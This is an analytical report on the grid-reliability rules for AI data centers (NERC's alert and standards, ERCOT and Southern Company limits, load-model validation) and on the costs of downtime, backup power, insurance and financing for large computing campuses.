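The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued its alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists both sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" as reasons for the alert. The alert discusses disconnection at far greater length than oscillations.

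NERC addressed the alert to the companies that plan, own and operate the grid, although Malik wrote that it required big data centers to respond by 3 August. The grid companies had to acknowledge it by 11 May and answer up to 33 questions by 3 August. The alert states that it does not oblige them to carry out its seven "essential actions" and that NERC will not penalize those that don't.

| Essential action | Who should act | What it means for a developer |
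|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect better models | Grid planners | Provide UPS and protection settings, ramp rates and the site's intended use |
| 2. Study the effect on the grid | Grid planners | The area may have room for less load than the developer wants |
| 3. Redefine a "qualified change" | Planning coordinators | Growth, new settings or a switch to AI training can trigger new studies |
| 4. Test sites before operation | Transmission owners | Where possible, run at full load, at no load, and with voltage 10% above and below normal |
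| 5. Prevent load losses after ordinary faults | Grid planners and transmission owners | Share protection settings and improve the site's tolerance of dips |
| 6. Record disturbances | Transmission owners | Accept recorders or share data from existing ones |
| 7. Set up direct communication | Grid operators | Be reachable for operating instructions |

These actions can still become binding on a developer, because NERC tells transmission owners in the alert to put the data requirements into their connection rules, which developers must meet to get power. The fourth action could affect the schedule most. NERC wants the tests done with the computing equipment installed and running, so a failed test would come at the end of construction, when idle GPUs are most expensive.

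The alert is less useful for controlling power swings. It calls for a site's maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute but does not specify the interval over which to measure it. During a training cycle, power can fall and recover within a second. A site that sheds 500 MW in one second is ramping at 30,000 MW per minute, but its average ramp rate over the whole minute could be close to zero.

### What the responses showed

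NERC does not appear to have published a summary of the August responses by early December. It planned to send an anonymized report to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Even a full summary would mainly show what grid companies do and intend to do, since most of the questions are about whether their practices already include each action and, if not, when they will.

Responses to NERC's earlier, milder Level 2 alert are public. They showed limited recording of how large loads behave during disturbances, according to MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations*. A presentation from EPRI, an electricity research institute, adds that grid companies lacked specific procedures for modeling and commissioning large loads. Many were waiting for or coordinating with another organization, usually the regional grid operator.

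Malik, writing in August 2026, attributes the finding about 33 GW of data centers to a September report, which must date from 2025 or earlier. The finding is therefore not a result of the Level 3 alert.

### From voluntary actions to standards

In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory reliability standards for computational loads by the end of the year, and a plan for further work by 1 March 2027. NERC had already proposed the year-end date, so the order made that voluntary deadline enforceable, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules* (2026) explains.

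The alert had described a draft under which NERC would register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts. On 19 August, NERC raised the thresholds and split the registration between a site's owner and its operator, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reported that the standards that passed the final ballot in October apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards cover cryptocurrency mining and other data center computing as well as AI, under the proposed definition of a site that PJM (2026) reproduced in a September presentation.

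NERC's board adopted the first standards on 26 October, but they are not yet enforceable. One of them covers connection studies and modeling data, and is partly based on an existing standard for generators. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

In September, PJM (2026) proposed that large computing sites stay connected through specified disturbances in voltage and frequency and then restore their demand. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) set a threshold of 50 MW and a cutoff of 1 November 2026. It created a separate transition category for projects that had begun a connection study or signed a connection agreement by then. An older site that expands to 50 MW after the cutoff would have to comply as part of the expansion, so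 a developer adding halls in phases could face new requirements partway through.

### What a load model does

Grid planners can't short-circuit a transmission line to see what a new data center does, so they simulate it. A load model is the set of equations that represents the site in that simulation. The simplest kind relates power to voltage:

power = normal power × [a × v² + b × v + c]

Here v is the voltage as a fraction of normal, and a, b and c add up to one. For a plain electric heater, a is one and the others are zero, so at half the normal voltage the heater draws a quarter of its normal power. Server power supplies are designed to keep their power constant, so c is close to one. At half the voltage they draw twice the current, which makes the voltage drop on the grid worse.

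This formula leaves out the UPS, which may disconnect the computers before the current doubles. NERC's alert therefore sets the minimum as a model called PERC1 or an equally capable one. PERC1 specifies how low the voltage must fall, and for how long, before part of the load disconnects from the grid. It also specifies when that load reconnects and how fast its demand ramps up.

The composite load model, an older and widely used alternative, has no time delays for leaving the grid or returning to it. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, NERC warns in its technical reference that using the model's electronic-load component for data centers gives "optimistic results that will conceal valid reliability impacts". That may be why NERC found about three-quarters of the models for 33 GW of data centers inadequate, though Malik's article doesn't give NERC's criteria. A model could also be inadequate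 because the data center's owner never disclosed the UPS settings or changed them after submitting the model.

These errors can affect how much a developer may build. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, uses model data from data centers to calculate a cap on their total demand. If the models overstate how much load a fault would disconnect, the cap is lower than it needs to be, and if they understate it, the grid is at risk.

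### Which models match real events

Cheerla and Yogarathnam, two independent researchers, reviewed 160 documents in November 2026 to find out how well engineers had tested these models. They found no case in which engineers had successfully tested a fixed model of a specific data center against a measured disturbance not used to tune it.

| Kind of model | Strongest check in the review |
|---|---|
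| Simple voltage formula | Grid records show nearly constant power during dips, but nobody tested a model formally |
| Composite load model | Default settings failed to match measured dips in two studies |
| PERC1 | No comparison with a measured data center event |
| Detailed electrical model of a whole site | One event at a cryptocurrency mine, reproduced after tuning |
| Detailed electrical model of one device | Laboratory tests |
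| Model driven by computing activity | Records of processor use, not of power drawn from the grid |
| Model of electrical resonance inside a site | Measurements inside data centers |

One of the two composite-model studies examined a site of about 200 MW that stayed connected while its voltage fell to half of normal. Its current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amps, as the constant-power formula predicts, but the standard data center version of the composite model did not match the site's behavior. In the other study, the simulated current was off by 112% during a deep voltage dip and 22% during a shallow one. Tuning the model separately to each dip reduced the errors to 9% and 6.6%, but the study did not test the tuned settings on a new event.

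A data center's response to voltage dips is hard to predict from a single event. One Dominion site shed about 20% of its load when voltage fell to 72% of normal for 67 milliseconds. Seven weeks later, it shed all of its load in a shallower dip, to 75% for 75 milliseconds. The site's settings may have changed in between. Some UPS controls also count dips and disconnect from the grid only after a set number, such as three. PERC1 does not account for earlier dips.

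Cheerla and Yogarathnam use a hypothetical data center to show that a model can match a site's response to some voltage dips and still mispredict its response to others. They tuned the model until it matched the site's response to two dips to within about 1%, then stopped adjusting it. It predicted the response to a third dip well. For a fourth, it predicted that 40% of the load would disconnect, but about 75% did. When two dips came 1.5 seconds apart, it predicted that the site would reconnect to the grid, but the site stayed on battery.

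Only one person coded the review's sources, and utilities may have successful comparisons that they have not published. Still, the review is good evidence that an approved simulation does not yet prove how a site will behave.

### Staying connected in Texas

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has had numerical limits on disconnection in force since 1 August 2026. Cheerla and Yogarathnam summarize them as follows:

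| Voltage | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Below 20% of normal | 0.15 seconds |
| 20–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 110–120% | 2 seconds |

The site must also return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within 2 seconds after the voltage recovers. It therefore can't start its diesel generators at the first dip, because once started they have to run for a minimum time. The site needs batteries that can power the computers during the dip and controls that automatically return the load to the grid.

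This is far from past practice. PERC1's typical settings assume a delay of 4 to 10 seconds before the load returns and then a ramp of 10 to 15 seconds, so demand takes 13 to 23.5 seconds to reach 90%. A developer whose site behaves that way has to change the UPS settings or buy different equipment.

ERCOT also requires detailed dynamic models to verify that a site can comply, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). That affects the schedule because a developer can't model a UPS accurately before choosing it and deciding how it will operate. Changing suppliers late could require redoing the model.

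Rules elsewhere differ widely. Australia's rule, in force since 12 November, allows half a second for recovery, while Denmark's allows 20 seconds. California's proposal would add up all the dips in any 10-second period, which addresses UPS controls that count dips. The review lists no such provision in the Texas rule.

### Limiting oscillation at Southern Company

Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, limits power swings at the point where a site connects to the grid. Swings may not exceed 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, or 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. The utility assesses each 0.1 Hz band separately.

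These limits may apply to the amplitude, measured from the average to the peak. If so, the square-wave formula for training cycles implies that a site spending equal time at high and low power could swing by about 16 MW from trough to peak. Dominion's 100 MW data center, which swung by 10 to 15 MW, would probably pass. A gigawatt campus whose demand dropped by half would have an amplitude of 318 MW at its basic frequency, and would have to remove 97% of it. The limit is a fixed number of megawatts, so it is harder for larger campuses to meet.

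That affects which storage a developer should buy. If the campus completed a cycle every four seconds, batteries as slow as those simulated by You et al. would leave about 116 MW of oscillation. Their faster supercapacitors would leave 7.5 MW, within the limit. But the harmonic just above 5 Hz would still be almost 7 MW, above the 2.5 MW allowed there, so the developer would also need smoothing in the racks or GPUs.

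Southern Company's process can also delay full operation. The developer submits models of the site as planned, as built and as finally configured. Before declaring the site fully ready, the utility monitors it to check its performance and, "to the extent possible", the accuracy of the model. The utility has not stated how accurate the model must be, so developers can't be sure in advance that they will pass.

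### Ramp rates and a conflict between remedies

Numerical limits on how fast demand may rise or fall are harder to find. Cheerla and Yogarathnam's comparison of 15 sets of connection requirements lists none, and Ontario's draft specifies no ramp limit for a site recovering from a dip.

Recovery deadlines can require the steep ramps that equipment for smoothing power swings is designed to prevent. A 1 GW site in Texas that dropped to zero during a dip would have to regain 900 MW in two seconds, an average of 450 MW per second. If it returned as gradually as the Stanford rack battery lets grid power catch up, regaining that 900 MW would take 23 seconds.

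A developer therefore has to solve the two problems together. The controls could smooth demand slowly in normal operation and switch to restoring it faster after a dip, but engineers would also have to test that switch, preferably during a training job.

### The test site near Denver, and certification

In 2025 the National Laboratory of the Rockies set up a site near Denver for this kind of test, on behalf of the US Department of Energy. The site has GPUs and its own generation, and developers can use it to check whether their systems can handle AI's variable demand. Malik reports that one unnamed power supplier will test batteries, software and other smoothing equipment there. The laboratory does not appear to have published results from the site. The closest available evidence is its 2.5 MW generator test, in which a battery absorbed almost all of an artificial swing.

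A laboratory can test combinations of equipment before a developer installs hundreds of copies, but it can't show how those copies will interact across a gigawatt campus.

Certification currently offers even less proof. UL Solutions' established standards for UPS units and battery systems mainly cover safety risks such as fire and electric shock. Malik's article mentions no certificate for equipment that must endure constant power swings, and the company does not appear to have published results from tests of that endurance. Cheerla and Yogarathnam also found no accepted test framework that links grid operators' requirements to existing standards for equipment's tolerance of voltage dips. A buyer can therefore have a certified UPS without knowing whether the site will meet ERCOT's rule.

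### Developers' objections

Developers object mainly to having to provide proof before a site has run. One told an ESIG workshop in June that no field data exist before a site has power and that bench tests cover converters in isolation, not the whole site. It is also unclear who should validate a data center's model when one company owns the building and its tenant owns the computers. In Australia, an industry submission said that validating these models to the standard used for generators "may be infeasible".

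Grid operators have partly accommodated these complaints. In its alert, NERC asks for full-load and voltage tests only where they are possible, and lets the transmission owner decide whether they are. EirGrid lets data centers assess their own compliance and says it will not do electrical testing at grid level. Australia has asked its grid operator to write modeling guidelines for loads. Some limits have also loosened between drafts. Texas extended its recovery deadline from one second to two, and NERC raised its size threshold, though neither change is documented as a response to the complaints.

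The objection is sound for a site that has never had power, but it doesn't justify leaving the model unchecked once the site has power. Recorders like those NERC recommends would capture the site's response to ordinary faults, and engineers could tune the model to some of these events and test it on others. The developer at the workshop suggested that the model should match measurements to within 5% on power and 5 milliseconds on timing.

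Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, rejects the argument developers could also make that strict rules will slow construction. He wrote in November that the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to come online, and he considers this proof that firm rules need not hold back the market. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems to data centers and benefits from such rules. Early openings would show that developers can meet the standard on paper without long delays, but only a real fault will show whether the sites stay connected.

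## What the swings and the remedies cost

Developers pay for batteries, spare generators and grid tests before a site earns any money, so they have to compare that expense with the losses it might prevent. At current prices, Jason Hoffman of Switch is right that idle computing capacity costs more than the broken part, though how much more depends on what the computers were doing.

### What a minute of downtime costs

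Malik reported estimates of lost revenue from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, depending on the facility and its workload, but did not say who made them. The low end is close to the average of $8,851 a minute that Emerson Network Power and the Ponemon Institute calculated about ten years ago. Claims Journal's *When the Cloud Goes Dark* (2026) still cites that figure, which predates today's AI sites.

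At the high end, Holbrook and colleagues write that one gigawatt of computing capacity can earn $100 billion a year from inference. That works out to about $190,000 a minute. Earning that much would require the whole gigawatt to serve paying customers all year at today's prices, so the figure is a favorable case rather than an average.

Rental prices give a more cautious estimate, since they measure what customers pay for the hardware and not what they might earn with it. Microsoft's new AI data centers supply about 140 kW to each rack, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reveals the architecture powering its new Azure AI superfactory*. Each rack holds up to 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture*. One gigawatt would therefore run about 514,000 GPUs. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for a B200, a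 Blackwell chip, from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour on 1 October, as the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports. At that price, a gigawatt site earns

514,000 × $8.50 / 60 = about $73,000 a minute

or $38 billion a year. A market estimate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, which would make it $82,000 a minute. Both figures are probably too high for a large site, because customers who sign long contracts usually pay less than the short-term rate.

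A data center owner that doesn't rent out its site still pays for chips and buildings that sit idle. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that Microsoft's site near Atlanta has 636 MW of computing power and cost $24.1 billion. At that cost per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site written off evenly over five years loses about $14,000 of its value every minute.

| Estimate of the loss per minute | 1 GW site | 50 MW site |
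|---|---|---|
| Inference revenue | $190,000 | $9,500 |
| Rental at Nebius's list price | $73,000 | $3,600 |
| Cost of idle chips and buildings | $14,000 | $700 |

Malik's range is therefore credible, but it is wide mainly because sites differ in size. Losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute requires about a gigawatt or more of high-revenue inference. For most AI sites, a loss of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a minute is more realistic.

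### Interrupted training

The $190,000 figure is based on revenue from inference, but training causes most power swings. A site that only trains models has no paying users, so the rental price is a better measure of what its time is worth.

A training job loses more than the minutes without power, because operators have to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. If the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an interruption wastes 15 minutes of work on average. A five-minute outage at a gigawatt site would waste at least 20 minutes of computing, which costs $1.5 million at the rental price, and a one-second outage would cost almost $1.1 million.

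Availability figures don't show this difference. Five nines (99.999%) availability allows either one 5.3-minute outage a year or about 315 one-second outages. The one-second outages would cost a training site roughly $340 million in total, over 200 times as much as the single long one.

Some campuses run training and inference on the same power supply. There, a power swing from a training job could trip the generators and stop inference in the next building, and the operator would lose inference revenue. An operator with spare capacity elsewhere could redirect users' requests and lose much less.

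### Can 80% uptime be right?

The anonymous financier who gave Malik the 80% figure also said investors in certain projects could feel the effects within 12 to 24 months. If a gigawatt site lost all its power for 73 days a year, it would forgo $7.7 billion at the rental price or $20 billion at the inference figure. Either loss exceeds the roughly $5 billion cost of an islanded power plant for the site.

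The claim is hard to accept literally for a big site, because the owner could buy a second power plant with one year's losses. The figure is also far outside what others report. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, or six hours of downtime a year. They have seen islanded projects plan for 99% or 99.9% availability, which allows 3.7 days or nine hours of downtime a year, respectively.

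The financier may have meant something milder, such as the share of time a site runs at full power. If a site has ten generators and no spares, and each generator is available 95% of the time, all ten run together only 60% of the time. Yet on average they can supply 95% of the site's power. If the operator can switch off a few racks when a generator stops, the site loses about 5% of its computing, not 40%. The figure could also describe a site's first months, when crews are still fixing faults, or include broken GPUs.

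Holbrook and colleagues mention increasingly frequent "market chatter" about reliability. Such chatter makes it more likely that some sites are in trouble, but it doesn't support a particular number. The 80% uptime figure comes from one unnamed source, with no site or definition of uptime given, so it is best treated as a warning to check a project's records, not as an input to a financial model.

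### A developer's account

The table below estimates the main costs for a gigawatt campus. The electricity and battery figures both use assumed prices, in the battery's case because batteries built for constant power swings have no standard public price.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | $4.4 million an hour | Nebius's list price |
| Opening one month late | $3.2 billion in postponed revenue | Nebius's list price |
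| Training slowed by filler computation | Up to $1.1 billion a year | Meta's limit of 3%, at Nebius's list price |
| Electricity for filler | $53 million a year | 876 gigawatt-hours at an assumed $60 per MWh |
| 500 MWh battery storage system | $150 million | Assumed $300 per kilowatt-hour, installed |
| One spare 100 MW generator | $310–500 million | A tenth to a sixteenth of a $5 billion plant |
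| Whole islanded power plant | About $5 billion | Holbrook and colleagues |
| One percentage point more interest | $200 million a year | Holbrook and colleagues' $20 million per MW for a site with its own power, all borrowed |

A battery would pay for itself by preventing 34 hours of downtime valued at the rental price, or about a week if downtime is valued only by the cost of idle chips and buildings. Even if the battery actually cost three times as much, a developer who expected power swings to reduce availability to anywhere near 80% should buy it.

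A small battery that needs frequent replacement costs about as much per year as a large one that lasts longer, because wear depends on how much energy passes through the cells, not on how many cells share it. The 500 MWh battery that smooths a constant 500 MW swing lasts 2.3 years at 5,000 full cycles, so it costs about $65 million a year. A 21 MWh UPS battery on the same duty lasts five weeks, but each replacement costs only about $6 million at the same price per kilowatt-hour, so a year of replacements also costs roughly $65 million. The small battery's main drawback is the work of replacing it ten times a year. If each replacement stopped the site for two hours, the downtime would cost about another $90 million a year.

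A 3% slowdown from filler computation would cost about $1.1 billion a year, about twenty times as much as the electricity for the filler, because the chips are so much more valuable than the power they use. Meta reported a slowdown of less than 3%, so the real cost may be well below that. Even a 0.5% slowdown would cost about $190 million a year, more than the assumed price of the battery.

Delay costs more than anything else in the table that a developer can choose. Opening a gigawatt site one month late postpones as much revenue as the site would lose by running at about 92% availability for a year. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) says developers are planning gas plants to get the "huge financial rewards" of starting quickly. The incentive to start quickly probably explains why new sites have too little smoothing equipment, a shortage that several of Malik's sources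 described. A developer who expects to wait months for batteries can reasonably open without them, as long as the swings don't wreck the generators in the meantime.

The cost of delay also depends on when the developer buys the chips. If half a million GPUs are already in the building, a month's delay wastes about $630 million of the chips' and building's value. If the extra engineering happens before anyone orders the chips, as it may have at Project Kilby, the delay postpones much of the spending along with the revenue.

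### How many spare generators pay for themselves

The ten-unit site from the five-nines calculation can show when spare generators stop being worth their price. Suppose each unit supplies 100 MW and the site must shut down completely whenever fewer than ten are available.

| Unit added | Downtime avoided each year | Value at rental price | Value at inference revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th | 144 hours | $630 million | $1.6 billion |
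| 14th | 23 hours | $102 million | $268 million |
| 15th | 3.3 hours | $14 million | $37 million |
| 16th | 25 minutes | $1.8 million | $4.7 million |

Spread over 20 years, a spare unit costs $16 million to $25 million a year before interest. The fourteenth unit is worth well over that at both rental and inference prices, but the fifteenth is worth it only at inference prices. The sixteenth, which takes the site past five nines, is worth far less than it costs at either price. If the site could shed a tenth of its load instead of stopping, these values would fall by roughly nine-tenths, and even the fourteenth unit would be worth less than it costs at the rental price.

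The calculation leaves out some reasons to buy more. Contract penalties may exceed the lost revenue, and repeated interruptions set a training job back by more than their total length. Even so, a developer worried about power swings would get more from a $150 million battery than from a sixteenth generator, because a swing affects all sixteen at once.

### Microsoft's case for less backup

Microsoft went further at its Atlanta site, where it left out on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution (two separate power feeds to each rack) for the GPUs. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft says it could do this because it chose the site for its reliable grid power, which can deliver 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%. It says leaving out the equipment saves customers money and lets the site open sooner.

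The decision makes financial sense on these estimates. Four nines allows 47 more minutes of downtime a year than five nines, worth about $2.2 million at 636 MW and the rental price. Cutting the site's estimated $24.1 billion cost by 1% would save $241 million, enough to cover that loss for a century. Frequent short interruptions would weaken the case. "Capable of" four nines describes the site's design, and Microsoft does not appear to have published its outage record.

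Neowin reports that Microsoft's design uses energy storage to buffer power swings, so the company has removed backup equipment, which covers a loss of supply, but kept equipment that steadies demand. Operators who want to cut costs should consider the two separately. Rules on voltage dips, such as those in Texas, may also limit how much operators elsewhere can save by removing backup.

Microsoft wanted 99.999% reliability from Kilby, according to Chris James. One possible explanation is that it plans a similar design in West Texas, with little backup in the building itself. The power plant would then have to provide the reliability that a UPS and diesel generators would otherwise add. Microsoft has not said that it plans such a design.

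Holbrook and colleagues, who track the expected uptime of more than 30 data center designs, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, also report a clear move toward lower redundancy. The insurance broker Brown & Brown, however, writes in *Powering the Future of Digital Infrastructure* that tolerance for interruption keeps falling. Brown & Brown sells cover against interruptions and writes about data centers in general, whereas the SemiAnalysis evidence comes from AI designs. A training job can restart after an interruption, but banks and online shops still need uninterrupted service.

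### Who pays when the power fails

At Colossus, xAI built its own power plant, so it bears the whole loss. Most other AI companies buy computing capacity or power from someone else, so who pays depends on their contracts. Holbrook and colleagues describe several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who is responsible for the power plant | Main risk for the AI or cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| It builds the plant itself | The company | Bears every loss |
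| One developer supplies data center and power | The developer | The developer may be unable to cover a large loss |
| Separate contracts for data center and power | The power developer | Pays for one while waiting for the other |
| A specialist sells power as a service | The specialist, with guaranteed capacity and uptime | The guarantee may cover only part of the loss |
| A utility supplies the site | The utility | Weaker penalties for late or interrupted supply |

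Even a strict power contract can shift only a small part of the loss to the supplier, and whoever sells the computing bears the rest. At 80% availability, the customer of a gigawatt site would lose $7.7 billion a year in computing revenue at the rental price, more than the entire cost of the supplier's plant. No supplier could promise to repay that and stay in business. A contract can still make the supplier forfeit its own fees, which gives it a reason to keep the plant running.

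Power swings can also lead to disputes over who is at fault for damage. If months of swings in a customer's GPU load crack a turbine, the supplier can blame the customer, who can reply that the supplier knew it was serving an AI data center. A contract could settle this in advance by limiting how fast and how far demand may swing and requiring recorders at the connection to show whether the customer kept to the limits. Public accounts of these contracts don't show whether any include such a clause. For example, outsiders can't tell from the take-or-pay terms at Kilby who pays if Microsoft's demand damages the plant.

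Equipment warranties ordinarily cover repair or replacement of a faulty part, but not the revenue lost while it is out of service. The manufacturer may also refuse a claim if the owner ran the equipment outside its specified operating conditions. A full refund for a battery that wears out in five weeks would be $6 million, about as much as the site earns in 90 minutes.

### Where insurance falls short

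Business interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses during an outage, but usually only if something on the insured site has been physically damaged. *Powering the Data Center Boom*, by the broker Gallagher, lists this among several gaps in coverage, along with failures at a third party's generator and on the lines between a data center and its power source. If a power swing trips working generators, the site could lose power without the physical damage that a claim usually requires.

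Coverage is harder to determine for a cracked turbine. The damage is physical, but property policies ordinarily exclude gradual wear, and torsional fatigue can build up for months before the shaft breaks. The owner and insurer might therefore dispute whether the break was a sudden accident or the result of wear. The law firm Bracewell (2026) warns that equipment failures create gaps in data center coverage and that claims become more complicated when several insurers share a program.

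Other policies fill only some of the gaps. Insurance Journal's *Lack of Proper Insurance Coverage for Data Centers Presents Pitfalls* (2025) cites two specialists who found that no policy they reviewed fully covered power outages. Some excluded the data center's liability to its customers, though buyers can often negotiate these exclusions. Construction insurance tends to leave out the GPUs, according to Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026). Gallagher notes that a campus can be partly in operation and partly under construction, with different policies for each part. If a power swing from a finished hall damages equipment in an unfinished one, the parties could therefore dispute which policy applies.

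Insurance Business' *SLA exposure is biggest operational risk for data centers* reports that a data center may also owe its customers penalties whether or not its insurer pays, and that one failure could put the owner in breach of its loan terms.

Parametric insurance pays a set amount once measured downtime passes a threshold, so the insurer and the operator don't have to argue about damage. *What Data Center Fires Teach Us About Downtime Risk*, published by Parametrix, which sells this insurance, recommends it to operators and investors. It suits outages from power swings because a meter can record when the power failed without anyone having to prove why. But an insurer needs to know how often outages happen before it can set a price, and islanded AI sites have very little operating history.

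Ordinary insurance costs little compared with these uncovered losses. The construction magazine ENR cites estimates of more than $2 trillion in insurable data center assets and $10.6 billion in annual premiums. That is about 0.5% of insured value, or roughly $100 million a year for a $20 billion campus. A 25% increase in premiums would add about $25 million. But the average includes many conventional sites, and an off-grid AI campus may cost much more to insure.

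Buying enough insurance is a bigger problem. An industry source told ENR that nobody can really buy $20 billion of cover for a $20 billion project. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* forecasts that some large sites will have $10 billion to $30 billion of insurable value during construction alone, compared with $5 billion to $10 billion for the largest bridges and tunnels. Still, the market has adapted fast. Power Magazine's *Power at Any Cost?* says insuring a $20 billion campus was nearly impossible three years ago and is now discussed weekly.

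### Insurers and lenders since August

Insurers have become more openly cautious since Malik's article. In September, *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) described skeptical insurers as a new problem for developers, on top of equipment shortages and permitting delays. In October, *Data center business interruption exposure starts outside the building* (Rosanes, 2026) warned that an undamaged site can still lose days of operation. By late November, three financial regulators had each given a different answer on the risk, and none had settled who pays when a site goes offline, according to *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026).

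On-site power makes data centers harder to insure because it combines two businesses that insurers normally cover separately. Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks*, citing Brown & Brown, says that data center insurers may lack expertise in energy, while energy insurers aren't always set up for huge computing sites. Gallagher advises developers to document maintenance, testing and commissioning. Its advice doesn't mention power swings, but a record of how the generators handled a training job would be the kind of evidence insurers want.

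Lenders talk mostly about whether a project can get power at all. In October, *AI credit boom shifts focus to infrastructure bottlenecks* (Asthana, 2026) listed power shortages and permitting among the risks that lenders were trying to locate. Two weeks later, *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026) called the availability of electricity, readiness to build and the quality of tenants' commitments decisive. In November, *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reported that Kathryn Burke of the insurance broker Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss their one-to-two-year schedules. None of these accounts attributes a higher interest rate or a refused loan to power swings.

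The best-known credit downgrade doesn't either. Axios reports that S&P cut Oracle's rating to one step above junk because of its enormous data center spending, which includes on-site power. Investors are still willing to finance such projects. The Information's *How Investors Are Financing On-Site Power to Break AI Bottlenecks* describes large financing pledges this autumn.

For developers, the most useful response may be to show lenders real operating data. One percentage point of interest on a $20 billion campus costs more in a year than the assumed price of the 500 MWh battery. If records from a working site persuaded lenders to drop a one-point premium, the savings would cover the battery's price in nine months, even if it prevented no outages.
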